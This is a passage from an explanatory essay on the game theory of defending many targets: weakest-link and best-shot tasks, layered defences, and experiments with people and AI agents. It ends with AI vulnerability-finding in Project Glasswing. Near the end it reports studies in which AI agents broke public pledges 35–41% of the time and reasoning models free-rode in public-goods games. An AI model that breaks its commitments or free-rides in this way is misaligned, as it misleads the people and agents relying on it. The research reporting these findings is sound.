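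| X = 5, Y = 1 | 2 targets | 5 targets | 10 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the attacker stays at home | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Chance that the defender protects nothing | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Range of force on a target when a side does act | 0 to 5 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| Chance that the defence holds | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

These strategies require each side to exceed its budget at some times and stay under it at others. Aghajan, Paarporn and Marden (2023), in *The Defense of Networked Targets in General Lotto games*, allow a side to use any random mixture of allocations as long as its expected total stays within its budget. The original Blotto game forbids any single allocation above the budget. The looser rule makes the mathematics far easier, and Paarporn and Marden note that it makes little difference in the ordinary game, where every battlefield counts separately, once there are ten or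 more battlefields.

Capping the attacker's force makes a large difference in the weakest-link game. If the attacker could never send more than 1 unit, a defender with 5 could put 1 unit on each of five targets and never lose, so the probabilities of 0.80 and 0.50 would both become 1. With ten targets, the defender could match the attacker's full force at only five, so it would succeed at most half the time. The formula suits an attacker that can save up for a rare, large attack. It underestimates the defender's chances when the defender knows the greatest force that could arrive and has enough units to match it at every target.

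### Hidden defences and shared ones

Concealment also matters. Arce and colleagues defend the assumption that both sides choose at once by arguing that governments can hide their defences or move patrols at random. A defender with 5 units who visibly put half a unit on each of ten targets would lose every time to an attacker with 1 unit. *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2017) describes work by Robert Powell on a defender who knows which targets are most vulnerable but hesitates to strengthen them, because that would show the attacker which ones they are.

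Aghajan and colleagues compare networks in which the defender keeps a link only by winning at both ends. Suppose each side has 6 units and cannot randomise. In a star, where every link runs to one centre, the attacker can cut all the links by sending everything to the centre. In a ring of six nodes, it can be sure of cutting only two of the six links. Once both sides can randomise and need only keep to their budgets on average, the two networks are equally hard to defend, and the defender keeps a quarter of the links on average in each. The star's centre is still an attractive target, but the attacker can no longer be sure of sending more units there than the defender.

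Some defences protect every target at once. *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010) calls spending on them "infrastructure investment" and gives the example of a command centre that serves all battlefields. A software patch that every computer installs automatically would be another. Suppose that raising the defence of all ten targets by one unit costs 2 units instead of 10. The defender would have protected them equally anyway, so this cost replaces n in the formula. With X = 5 and Y = 1, the chance of success rises from 0.25 to 0.80, and adding targets no longer changes it if the same investment covers them too. But one flaw in a shared defence could expose everything it covers.

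### Defenders who give up

In the table, the defender of ten targets protects nothing half the time. This can also happen when budgets aren't fixed. In *Asymmetric Conflict*, Clark and Konrad (2007) let each side decide how much to spend, and a side's chance of winning each target is its share of the money spent there. They find that the defender sometimes surrenders without spending anything. If there are many targets, the defender's expected payoff is zero, even if it has an advantage at each one.

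*The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* states when this happens. Let v_D be what the defender gains by holding everything and v_A what the attacker gains by taking one target. If v_D is at least (n − 1)v_A, the defender always fights. Otherwise it fights with probability

v_D / ((n − 1)v_A).

Suppose there are four targets, and the defender values holding all of them at 200 while the attacker values winning at least one at 80. The attacker spends 5.3 on each target, and the defender, when it fights, spends 15.8 on each. The defender then wins any particular target 75% of the time but wins all four only 32% of the time. That chance is worth about 63 to the defender, which equals its total spending on the four targets. It therefore gains nothing by fighting, and in equilibrium it gives up 17% of the time. If it always fought, the attacker would spend more, and the defender would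 lose on average by fighting.

A smaller, partial defence would not help, because the attacker needs only one gap. Here the attacker spreads its effort over all four targets, since the first units of effort on each target raise the attacker's chances the most. When the larger force always wins, the attacker concentrates on one target, as in Paarporn and Marden's game. The defender surrenders under either rule, and with these values it would do so 37.5% of the time if the larger force always won.

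For a threat to civilization, v_D should be very large. If humanity had 1,000 times as much at stake as the attacker, it would always fight for up to 1,001 targets. But a country that defended the targets alone and counted only its own hundredth of that stake would begin to give up once there were more than 11. Free riding, which weakens ordinary public goods, can therefore lead a defender with too many targets to surrender completely.

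### Spare parts

Redundancy reduces the defender's exposure in Kovenock and Roberson's 2017 model. The defender must hold every essential target but needs only one survivor in each group of backups. Each essential target adds 1 to the defender's exposure, while a group of n backups adds only 1/n. The attacker strikes at most one essential target or one group. If it chooses a group, it has to attack every backup, while the defender protects just one without letting the attacker predict which.

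One of their diagrams shows sixteen targets, of which six are essential and the rest form two groups of five that back one another up. The exposure is 6 + 1/5 + 1/5 = 6.4. If the defender has sixteen times as much at stake as the attacker, the attacker's equilibrium chance of success is 20%, compared with 50% if all sixteen targets were essential. Adding one backup for each of the six essential targets would lower the exposure to 3.4 and the attacker's chance to 11%. These figures assume that an attack which destroys one component leaves its backup intact, which may not hold if both have the same flaw.

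With enough redundancy, the attacker has the weakest-link task. Paarporn and Marden describe a defender who needs to keep one path open through a network, for example to deliver supplies or messages, while the attacker must block every path. Suppose each path has four nodes, the defender must hold all four to keep that path open, and both sides have the same amount at stake. Kovenock and Roberson's results, with the roles exchanged, give the defender a one-in-eight chance of keeping a path open if there is only one, and a three-in-eight chance if there are three separate paths.

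### Layers against routes

The same contrast appears when an attack has to pass several barriers. Suppose that a route has five layers of defence and each independently stops half the attacks that reach it. An attack gets through with probability (1/2)⁵, or 3%. If there are twenty such routes and the attacker tries each once, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − (31/32)²⁰, or 47%. More generally, with L layers on each of n routes and a probability q of passing each layer, the chance of a breach is

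1 − (1 − q^L)ⁿ.

| Layers on each route (each stops half) | 1 route | 5 routes | 20 routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 49% | 93% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 15% | 47% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 4% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.9% |

When breaches are rare, adding one layer to every route roughly offsets doubling the number of routes. The cost still grows faster than the number of routes, because the defender has to build the original layers on the new routes and an additional layer on all of them.

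The "Swiss cheese" model of safety treats each layer of defence as a slice of cheese with holes in it, so an accident happens only if the holes line up. This is reassuring about a single route, but the model leaves out how many routes there are. Some writers on defence against hostile AI systems add a "single domain theorem": if an attacker can win in one domain, such as hacking or biological weapons, and winning there is enough to take over, it has defeated the whole defence, however good the layers in other domains are.

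The theorem is the weakest-link rule applied to domains, and it is true almost by definition. Its weakness is the word "can", which covers both an attacker that would win in a domain 3% of the time and one that would win there 97% of the time. These are very different dangers, and layers of defence make the difference between them. The theorem also applies only to domains whose loss would be fatal by itself. A long power cut would be a disaster, but engineers could restore the grid while other defences held.

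The theorem is still a useful warning against judging a defence by its average number of layers. Suppose that nineteen routes have five layers and the twentieth has one. An attacker that knows this and has a single try will use the twentieth route and succeed half the time. Adding a sixth layer to each of the other nineteen would raise the average from 4.8 to 5.75 but leave the attacker's chance unchanged. Adding four layers to the weak route would cut that chance to 3%.

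A layer's effect also depends on whether it covers one route or all of them. Screening DNA orders obstructs an attack that needs synthetic DNA but does nothing against an attack on a power grid. Restricting a dangerous AI system's access to computers and the internet would obstruct both attacks if the system needed that access to carry them out. If every attempt on all twenty routes had to pass through a shared layer that independently stopped half of them, the chance of a breach would fall from 47% to 27%. Achieving the same reduction with separate layers would require adding one to each of the twenty routes.

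### When one detection is enough

Computer security specialists have their own version of the IRA's statement. They call it the "defender's dilemma", because an intruder needs only one way in and the defender must guard them all. Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, argued that the positions reverse once the intruder is inside the network, because the intruder must then avoid leaving any sign that would lead the defender to respond. Bianco (2022), in *Five Lies and a Truth*, calls this the "attacker's dilemma". The attacker has to get every phase of the attack right, while the defender needs to detect the attack only once.

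Security Magazine illustrates the point with ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack methods. An intruder typically starts with reconnaissance, acquires resources and gains entry, and then still has several stages to complete. If an attack takes ten steps and the defender has a 10% chance of noticing each one, the attacker goes unnoticed 35% of the time. If the defender's chance rises to 30% per step, that falls to 3%.

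The two dilemmas are compatible. An attacker benefits from being able to choose among routes, but the defender benefits because the attacker has to complete every step of the route it chooses. Which effect is larger depends on the numbers of routes and steps, as it does with layers.

Defenders who notice an attack may also fail to stop it. If the response to an alarm works half the time, a 10% chance of detection at each step becomes a 5% chance of stopping the attack at that step, and the attacker completes all ten steps 60% of the time. Bejtlich warns that detection depends on how much of the network the security team can see, and that other people often control this because they own the computers. Some attacks also have few steps after the harmful one. A laboratory that identifies a pathogen after its release may save many lives, but it cannot undo the release.

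In *How Agentic AI Reshapes Security Economics*, Bianco applies the argument to AI agents and calls every minute an attacker spends inside a network a liability. Bianco wrote both pieces for Splunk, which sells monitoring software, so the optimism about detection also helps sell Splunk's products. The argument is sound when attacks are slow, but an AI agent that got through the later stages in a few minutes would leave little time for a human to respond, so the defender would need an automatic response.

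A large attack usually helps the defender because, as Bejtlich observes, a larger intrusion is more likely to attract notice. If each compromised computer has a 1% chance of giving the intruder away, 100 of them together have a 63% chance. An attack on civilization would often have to be large, which makes secrecy harder. A pathogen is a dangerous exception because the attacker can release a small amount and let it spread on its own.

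Detecting and stopping one attempt leaves the attacker free to try again. Suppose each attempt has to pass the five layers above, so that one in 32 succeeds, and the attacker can try without limit. If failure has no consequences, the attacker will eventually get through. If one failed attempt in ten leads to the attacker's capture, the overall chance of success is 24%. If half do, it is 6%. Finding and disabling the attacker can therefore reduce the risk more than adding another layer, and it protects every target at once.

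### Pushing attacks onto others

So far, one defender has been responsible for all the targets. When each target has its own defender, protecting one can send the attacker to another. Defenders who ignore this harm to others may protect their own targets too much, whereas under the summation and weakest-link rules they usually do too little because they ignore how their efforts benefit others.

*Multidefender Security Games* (Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik, 2015) begins with n defenders who each own one target. Each defender chooses the probability of guarding its target. The attacker observes these probabilities and strikes the least protected target, choosing at random if several are tied. A defender loses the target's value, v, if the attacker strikes it while it is unguarded, and guarding a target with probability 1 costs c.

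Suppose that ten companies each own a power station with v = 5 and c = 1, and that each guards its station half the time. Each has a one-in-ten chance of being the target and an expected loss of 0.25 from the attack. A company that raises its guard from 50% to 51% pays another 0.01 and escapes the attack, because the attacker now prefers the other nine. Those nine have the same reason to raise their guard, and the increases stop only when all ten companies guard their stations all the time. No company will then cut back, because the attacker would choose its station. Together the ten companies spend 10 to prevent a single loss of 5, and a hundred companies would spend 100 to prevent the same loss.

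A single owner of all ten stations would leave them unguarded and accept the loss. Partial mergers may not help. Two companies with five stations each would still guard all ten, because each could still push the attack onto the other.

The waste looks smaller in Lou and colleagues' more general model, which also counts the value of a target that nobody attacks. The ratio between the best total payoff and the equilibrium one no longer grows without limit as defenders join, although each company still pays for guards that the group would be better off without. Kovenock and Roberson mention a related model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, in which separate defenders overinvest even though an attack can spread from one to another like a computer virus.

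A defender can do better by helping a neighbour than by outdoing it. Paarporn and Marden describe two defenders who protect separate sets of targets against the same attacker, where each target counts separately. Suppose the two sets are equally valuable, and the strong defender has 4 units, the weak one has 1 and the attacker has 3. The attacker does best by sending 2 units against the weak defender and 1 against the strong one. On average, the weak defender then keeps 25% of the value of its targets, and the strong one keeps 87.5%.

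Now the strong defender openly gives the weak one a unit. Before the gift, the attacker was easily winning most of the weak defender's targets, so extra force there would have gained it little. Extra force is more useful now that the weak defender is stronger, so the attacker sends 2.45 units against it and 0.55 against the donor. The weak defender now keeps 41% of its targets and the strong one 91%. The gift has to be public because it benefits the donor only by changing where the attacker sends its forces. The donor would gain nothing by throwing the unit away.

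Overprotection depends on the victim bearing the loss. Lou and colleagues also study linked targets, such as parts of a power grid, where one failure can cause others. Protecting one target then makes a failure less likely to spread to its neighbours but more likely to start with them. When the links are weak, dividing the system among more defenders increases overspending. When the links are strong, a moderate number of defenders can spend far too little, although a very large number may spend close to the optimal amount because the two effects roughly offset each other.

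If a successful attack on any station cost all ten companies the full 5, no company would gain by pushing the attack onto another. They would again face a weakest-link task, and every common level of protection, from none to complete, would be an equilibrium. Complete protection would cost the ten companies 10 and save them 50, but they could stay stuck at a much lower level. Attacks that would ruin everyone are at this end of the range, where separate defenders are more likely to protect too little than too much.

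## What people do in experiments

Economists test these predictions by paying people, usually students, to play small versions of the games. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987) ran an early comparison of all three rules, with subjects playing in pairs, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*. When one partner could see the other's choice before choosing, free riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under best shot, as theory predicts. When both chose at once, they only partly reached the theoretical ideal.

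Duffy and Feltovich give the payoffs for a version of the best-shot game in *Does observation of others affect learning in strategic environments?* The first player invests between 0 and 9 units at $1.65 each. The second sees this and then chooses how much to invest. If Q is the larger investment, each player receives Q(41 − Q)/20 dollars. If the first player invests nothing, the second does best by investing 4 units, and the first then earns $7.40 and the second 80 cents. Together they earn $8.20, but they could have earned $13.95 if one had invested 9 units and the other nothing. Most play in Harrison and Hirshleifer's sequential experiment came close to the $7.40 and 80 cent split. Under a weakest-link rule with the same payoffs, 4 units each would be both an equilibrium and the optimum.

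People often refuse deals as unequal as this one. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. Proposers typically offer nearly half, and responders often reject much smaller offers. Prasnikar and Roth repeated the best-shot game and told the players each other's payoffs, but the first players still invested almost nothing. They attribute the difference to incentives. A proposer who offers little in the ultimatum game risks a refusal, whereas a first player who invests in the best-shot game mostly gives the second a reason to invest nothing.

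When contributions add up, people sometimes punish free riders. Gächter and colleagues found that second movers responded to some low first contributions by giving less than would have been best for themselves. This led first movers to give more than they otherwise would have, which helps to explain why going first was less of an advantage than Varian's model predicts.

### Why large groups sink to the minimum

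Harrison and Hirshleifer's result makes weakest-link tasks look easy. The best-known experiment on them points the other way. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), van Huyck, Battalio and Beil had groups of 14 to 16 students choose an effort from 1 to 7 in each of ten rounds. A student's payoff in dollars was

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

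Each student earned $1.30 in a round if everybody chose 7, and $0.70 if everybody chose 1. After each round the students learned only the group's minimum, which fell to 1 in every group within a few rounds and stayed there. But when some of the same students later played in fixed pairs, most pairs reached 7.

Pairs and large groups faced the same payoffs, but players in large groups needed more confidence in each of the others. Choosing 7 instead of 1 costs 60 cents and brings in an extra $1.20 if everyone else also chooses 7. If players consider only those two choices, 7 pays more on average when the chance that all the others will choose it is above 50%. A player with one partner therefore needs to be 50% sure that the partner will choose 7, while a player with 14 others, each deciding independently, needs to be 95% sure of each one.

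Recovery is also harder in a large group. In a pair, the player at the minimum can raise it alone, but if two players in a group of 15 are at the minimum, neither can raise it without the other. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, attributes the pattern to players' uncertainty about one another and the way they adapt from round to round.

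The two experiments are therefore compatible. Harrison and Hirshleifer's first mover had only one partner, who would see the first contribution and had good reason to match it. Van Huyck and colleagues' students had to guess what more than a dozen people would do. Taking turns helps less when only one member of a larger group goes first, because the others see what the leader does but still have to guess about each other. In another weakest-link experiment, leaders tried to set an example. Some groups improved, but most stayed at low levels, whether the leader had volunteered or the experimenters had picked one at random.

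### Groups of four under each rule

Croson, Fatas and colleagues (2015), in *Excludability*, tested all three rules with groups of four at the University of Valencia. Each student divided an endowment between a private account and a group project, which paid every member twice the group's average, minimum or maximum contribution, depending on the rule. Because the group size was fixed, the average works like a sum. The members chose simultaneously and then saw all four contributions without names. They played ten rounds and then, unexpectedly, ten more.

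| Rule | Contribution, first round | Contribution, last round | Contribution, all rounds | Level of the public good | Payoff as share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 40% | 10% | 31% | 31% | 65% |
| Weakest link | 42% | 17% | 22% | 13% | 52% |
| Best shot | 62% | 25% | 35% | 79% | 81% |

Here the weakest-link groups did worst and the best-shot groups did best, the reverse of what one would expect from Harrison and Hirshleifer. How much a group gave is a poor guide to how well it did. A best-shot group needs one member to give everything and the other three to give nothing, which is 25% of the group's endowment. These groups gave 35%, more than enough, but divided it badly. In the weakest-link groups, about two-fifths of what people gave was above the group's lowest contribution and so had no effect.

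Only six groups played under each of the first two rules and twelve under best shot, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Still, the weakest-link groups failed even though they were small and could see everyone's past contributions. With these payoffs, giving everything made sense only if a player was at least 79% sure that each of the other three would do the same. Seeing the last round's contributions evidently did not make players that confident about the next round.

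Croson and colleagues also tried excluding the lowest contributor from the project's benefits. Average contributions rose to 88% under the average rule and 99% under best shot, but only to 44% under the weakest-link rule, a rise that could have been due to chance. The excluded member's low contribution still set the level of the good for everyone else. That level rose to 61% of the maximum when the others also received the excluded member's share. Defenders can rarely use exclusion this way, because nobody can exclude a country from the benefit of preventing a pandemic. At most they can withhold something else, such as trade or aid.

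### Volunteers in larger groups

The best-shot groups in Valencia did better than the volunteer's dilemma formula predicts. If all four members randomised in the same way, each would contribute everything 21% of the time, and at least one would do so 60% of the time. The groups reached 79% of the highest possible level, though this involved some duplicated effort.

*Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) summarises experiments that vary the size of the group. Each person volunteers less often in a larger group, as the theory predicts, but experimenters typically do not find the predicted fall in the chance that at least one person volunteers. One of the experiments it cites, by Goeree, Holt and Smith, used groups of 2 to 12 people.

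A little unpredictable generosity is enough to produce this result. In the earlier example with a hundred potential volunteers, each acts 2.3% of the time, and nobody acts 9.8% of the time. If conscience or confusion raises each member's rate to 5%, the chance that nobody acts drops to 0.6%. The same unpredictability does serious harm in a weakest-link task. If 5% of people do nothing, for any reason, a group of ten has a 40% chance of including at least one of them. So large groups may be better at best-shot tasks than theory suggests and worse at weakest-link tasks.

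### Thresholds that nobody knows exactly

The 5% figure is close to the result of an experiment with 580 students at the Vienna Center for Experimental Economics. The students played in groups of ten, and each had 20 tokens. The first ten tokens a student gave cost 10 cents each, and any more cost 50 cents each. Every token given returned 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group missed a threshold, everyone lost €15. To meet it, every member had to give at least 15 tokens under the weakest-link rule, while under summation the group had to give 150 in total. In other versions, the students knew only that the threshold was between 10 and 20 tokens each, or between 100 and 200 in total.

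Each student first chose without communicating. The experimenters then formed new groups, and each member posted a non-binding pledge and a proposal for the group before choosing again. The students learned no results until the end.

| Average chance of reaching the threshold | Threshold known | Threshold uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link, no pledges | 30% | 2% |
| Weakest link, pledges | 90% | 15% |
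| Summation, no pledges | 30% | 37% |
| Summation, pledges | 60% | 50% |

When weakest-link groups could make pledges and knew the threshold, 99% of the students gave 15 tokens or more, and the groups' success rate was 90%. Uncertainty about the threshold cut that rate to 15%. The drop under summation was smaller and could have been chance. Even when the threshold was known to lie between 14 and 16 tokens, the success rate of weakest-link groups fell to 46%.

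Part of the weakest-link drop follows from the rules. If everyone gives 15 tokens, the group is certain to succeed when the threshold is 15, but has only a 55% chance when the threshold could be any whole number from 10 to 20. The rest of the drop, from 55% to 15%, came from a few people who gave little. Average contributions barely changed, but 5% of the students now gave nothing, and four groups in ten were certain to fail because a member gave fewer than 10 tokens. Under summation, other members could make up the difference.

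Standard theory predicts nearly the opposite. When the threshold could lie anywhere in a wide range, each member of a summation group has little influence on success, so the high-contribution equilibrium disappears. Under the weakest-link rule, one member's cut still affects everyone, so equilibria with high contributions survive. Earlier summation experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg did fit the theory, with success falling from 80% to 7% when the threshold became uncertain. Their subjects gave only about half of what they had pledged, whereas the Vienna students largely kept their pledges. Barrett and Dannenberg's subjects had played five practice rounds, which may have taught them not to believe pledges. The finding that summation groups can cope with uncertainty is therefore less secure than the finding that weakest-link groups cannot.

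Pledges tripled the success rate of weakest-link groups with a known threshold and doubled that of summation groups. Under the weakest-link rule, 77% of students gave exactly what they had pledged, compared with 52% under summation. A member who falls short of a weakest-link threshold is sure to cause the loss, while a member of a summation group can hope that somebody else has given extra. These figures support the case for public pledges that name a level everyone knows to be enough.

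Raising a known threshold makes groups less likely to reach it. Suleiman and Rapoport gave each member of five-person groups 5 tokens and set a summation threshold of 10, 15 or 20. As the threshold rose, contributions increased from 53% to 66% and then 73% of the tokens, but the share of groups that succeeded fell from 85% to 80% and then 39%. In a follow-up, members had unequal endowments of 3 to 7 tokens, a far smaller inequality than among real defenders, and only 12% of groups succeeded at the highest threshold.

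Groups can also elect one member to set everyone's contributions. In *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, Hamman, Weber and Woon found that groups that did this provided the public good in full, mainly by electing public-spirited leaders and replacing those who did not require full contributions. In some groups, though, a bare majority made the rest pay.

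### Attackers who concentrate anyway

Human attackers do not always follow the equilibrium either. In *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks*, Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta had people play the contest. When the larger force always won, attackers struck a single random target more than 80% of the time, as predicted. When a larger force only made winning more likely, the equilibrium was to spread their effort evenly over all the targets, but they still struck just one almost 45% of the time.

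This mistake helps the defender. In the earlier example with four targets, the attacker spends 5.3 on each and breaks through 68% of the time when the defender fights. Putting the same total on one target lowers that to 57%. A defender who plans for a perfectly calculating opponent will therefore be somewhat safer than expected against one like these students. An attacker with a computer to work out the odds might not make the same mistake.

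### AI agents in the same games

Researchers now run these games with AI language models as players. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) uses a weakest-link game in which ten agents choose efforts from 0 to 10. Each agent receives twice the group's lowest effort minus its own effort, which is the same ratio of benefit to cost that van Huyck and colleagues used. The game has eleven Nash equilibria, one for each effort level that all ten agents could choose together, but the paper lists only the worst, zero effort.

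*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports less encouraging evidence on pledges than the evidence from Vienna. Nine AI models publicly announced their choices before making them. In the volunteer's dilemma, they broke their word 35% to 41% of the time, with no trend as the group grew from 3 agents to 10. The paper classes some opportunities to deviate as "win-win", so a broken promise did not necessarily hurt the group.

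In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), agents cooperated but did not adapt when they played a collective-risk dilemma, in which a group must reach a threshold to avoid a shared loss. But *Corrupted by Reasoning* found that models trained to reason at length before answering became free riders in public-goods games. An agent that always contributed might suit a weakest-link task, but in a best-shot task a group of such agents would duplicate one another's work.

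### From students to states, firms and AI systems

Students in Valencia earned an average of €16, and a state defending itself against a pandemic has far more to lose. The theory depends on the ratio of the loss to the cost of preventing it, which may also be much higher for a state. If matching everyone else's full effort brings a benefit of 100 times its cost, a player needs only a 1% chance that all the others will do their part. With 14 others, the player then has to be 72% sure of each, instead of 95%. But with 190 others, roughly the number of countries in the world, it has to be 98% sure of each.

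States can also inspect one another, negotiate for years, and send money or staff to whoever is falling behind, as they did against smallpox. Most of the experiments ruled this out by design, so they probably exaggerate how often real weakest-link efforts collapse. But the students' task was easier in other ways. They knew the exact payoffs, most had the same endowment as their partners, and they lost little in a bad round. A government often does not know how much protection is enough, and it may be unable to try again after a catastrophe. The direction of an effect, such as the harm that an uncertain threshold does to weakest-link groups, is more likely to carry over to states than its size.

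Firms fall somewhere in between. They face national regulators and can sign contracts, but a DNA supplier deciding whether to screen orders may know as little about how carefully its competitors screen theirs as a student in an experiment knows about the other members of the group.

Experiments on AI systems are more realistic in one respect, because the model playing the game can be the same one a company deploys. However, the wording of the instructions may affect the result. The weakest-link instructions include an explicit warning that agents who choose high effort lose out if anyone chooses low effort. A model may also have been trained on descriptions of the classic experiments. The calculations above assume that players choose independently, which may not be true of copies of one model. Ten copies that reason identically could all choose high effort in a weakest-link task without any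 pledge, or all wait for one another in a best-shot task.

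## Real tasks that combine the structures

Most defence tasks have several stages, and the stages often follow different rules. Asteroid defence starts with a search to which every telescope adds something, and ends with a deflection that one country can carry out alone. Anyone who calls the whole task best-shot will overlook the search, which is the part that has fallen behind. Four steps help to sort such a task:

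1. Split it into stages, each of which produces something that the next stage needs.
2. At each stage, ask whether one defender's effort can replace another's. If one success serves everyone, the stage is best-shot. If efforts are interchangeable and add up, it is summation. If nobody can do a defender's part for it, and everyone suffers when it fails, the stage is weakest-link.
3. Ask whether an attacker can aim at the lowest contribution, in which case a high average gives little protection.
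4. Ask what a new technology would change about the first three answers.

If protection needs every stage to succeed, the overall chance of success is the product of the stages' chances. Three stages that succeed 90%, 20% and 50% of the time protect people 9% of the time. Perfecting the first stage would raise this only to 10%, while doubling the second stage's success rate would raise it to 18%. But some stages back each other up, as layers of defence do, so the task fails only if all of them fail.

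| Task and stage | Can one defender replace another? | Can an attacker aim at a gap? | Structure | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids: search | Yes, if they watch the same sky | No attacker | Summation | A space telescope that does most of the work |
| Asteroids: deflection | Yes | No attacker | Best shot | A late discovery, which calls for several launches |
| Pandemics: detection | Within a region | Yes, in a deliberate release | Summation with blind spots | Tests on travellers from unwatched regions |
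| Pandemics: vaccine design | Yes, if the designer shares it | Rarely | Best or better shot | One vaccine for a whole family of viruses |
| Disease eradication | Only through help in kind | No attacker, but the virus survives in any gap | Weakest link | A vaccine that is easier for outsiders to deliver |
| Screening DNA orders | No | Yes | Weakest link | Machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory |
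| Software: finding flaws | Yes, where people run the same code | Attackers search too | Close to best shot | AI models that anyone can run |
| Software: repair | Only with the maintainer's consent | Yes | Weakest link for a user who needs every program | AI that writes and tests repairs |
| Software: installation | No | Yes | Weakest link within a network | Automatic updates |

### Finding software flaws

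A single flaw in a program can let intruders into every computer that runs it. *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (Borek and Linksvayer, 2026) reports that the programming language PHP runs about 70% of the websites whose server language is known. Like much of the software that other programs depend on, PHP is open source, so anyone may read and reuse its code. The maintainers of such projects, who are often volunteers, decide which changes to accept. Because PHP's users share the same code, a flaw in it has to be found only once.

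AI has made finding flaws much easier. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that AI models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, giving selected organizations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model so that they can secure important software. Within seven weeks Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) concludes that progress used to depend on finding flaws but now depends on how fast people can verify, report and repair them.

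One model can therefore do this stage for everyone, but it doesn't have to be Mythos. Valsorda (2026), a software maintainer, observes that maintainers and attackers can now run language models that are as good as almost any security researcher. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. If Valsorda is right, finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone for long, because an attacker may soon find it too, and defenders have to finish the later stages before that happens.

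### How many flaws have maintainers repaired?

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the open-source part of the work. On 2 November they stood as follows.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, in 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
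| Repaired in the source code | 629 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower count of 217 repairs. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counted the entries that were labelled "fixed" as of 2 November in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the ledger with Anthropic's totals and found both numbers accurate, since the 217 are part of the 629. Anthropic's larger figure counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they answered the report. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) does not define the ledger's "fixed" label, so it is unclear why the other 412 lack it. Anthropic had not responded to a request for comment by 11 November, when Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws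 Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported on VulnCheck's count.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, had noticed the mismatch in September, when Anthropic's total was 421 and the ledger showed 202 (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). By November the ledger had gained only 15 repairs, while Anthropic's own total had risen by 208. The ledger is therefore a poor guide to the pace of repairs, although VulnCheck presents its slow growth as a sign that they have stalled.

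VulnCheck also seems to misread a jump in duplicates, from 2 to more than 1,600, as evidence that other people are finding the flaws first. In Anthropic's ledger, a duplicate is a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. Better evidence for VulnCheck's point is that maintainers had repaired 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them.

Even by the larger count, maintainers had repaired only 12% of the flaws reported to them, or about one in 60 of the candidates. Many of the reports were probably recent, since the number awaiting repair in the ledger more than doubled between September and November. The totals also leave out what Glasswing's partners repaired in their own products. CyberScoop reported that Mozilla alone found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model. Mozilla could take a flaw through both stages itself, while Anthropic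 has to wait for maintainers it does not control.

### Who does the checking

After a candidate flaw is found and before it is repaired, somebody has to check whether it is real. This is a summation task, because any competent reviewer can take the next candidate from the pile. Anthropic uses six outside firms and still cannot keep up, so it has sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without outside review, in some cases at the maintainers' request.

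Sending unreviewed reports shifts work from interchangeable reviewers to maintainers, who are hard to replace. It also wastes some of the maintainers' time. The firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed, but they reviewed only about a sixth of the total. By early November, the maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had assessed 25 reports from Anthropic. He judged that 19 described no vulnerability and six were of low severity. Claude also tends to overstate severity. Among published flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude classed 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%, according to Garrity.

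More checking can produce more repairs per report. Cornelißen runs a small scanning service that verifies each flaw before reporting it, and he says that maintainers have repaired 80% of the 120 flaws it found. He has an interest in this comparison, and it is easier to get flaws repaired in a few projects with eight each than in hundreds of projects with thousands between them. Still, finding more candidates adds little protection once maintainers have more reports than they can handle, just as raising one dyke adds no protection if the dyke next to it stays low.

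Many maintainers are willing to repair flaws but lack the time, so practical help suits them better than pressure. Anthropic's disclosure policy is to include a possible repair with a report when its tools can produce one, and to try to agree on a pace the maintainer can sustain. The maintainer still has to check the repair, because a bad one would reach everyone who uses the program.

### Installing repairs, and the cost of haste

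A repair protects only the computers that run it, and Anthropic warns that its count of repairs does not show how many people have installed them. Many organizations knowingly delay installing repairs. *$1bn Companies Twice as Likely to Leave Critical Flaws Unpatched* (Poireault, 2026) describes a survey of 1,300 security leaders commissioned by the security company Chainguard. At companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, 66% said they left serious flaws unrepaired at least sometimes, compared with 27% at companies with revenue below $250 million. The large companies' main reasons were disruption to operations and more profitable uses of their staff. Small companies more often had trouble testing the repairs.

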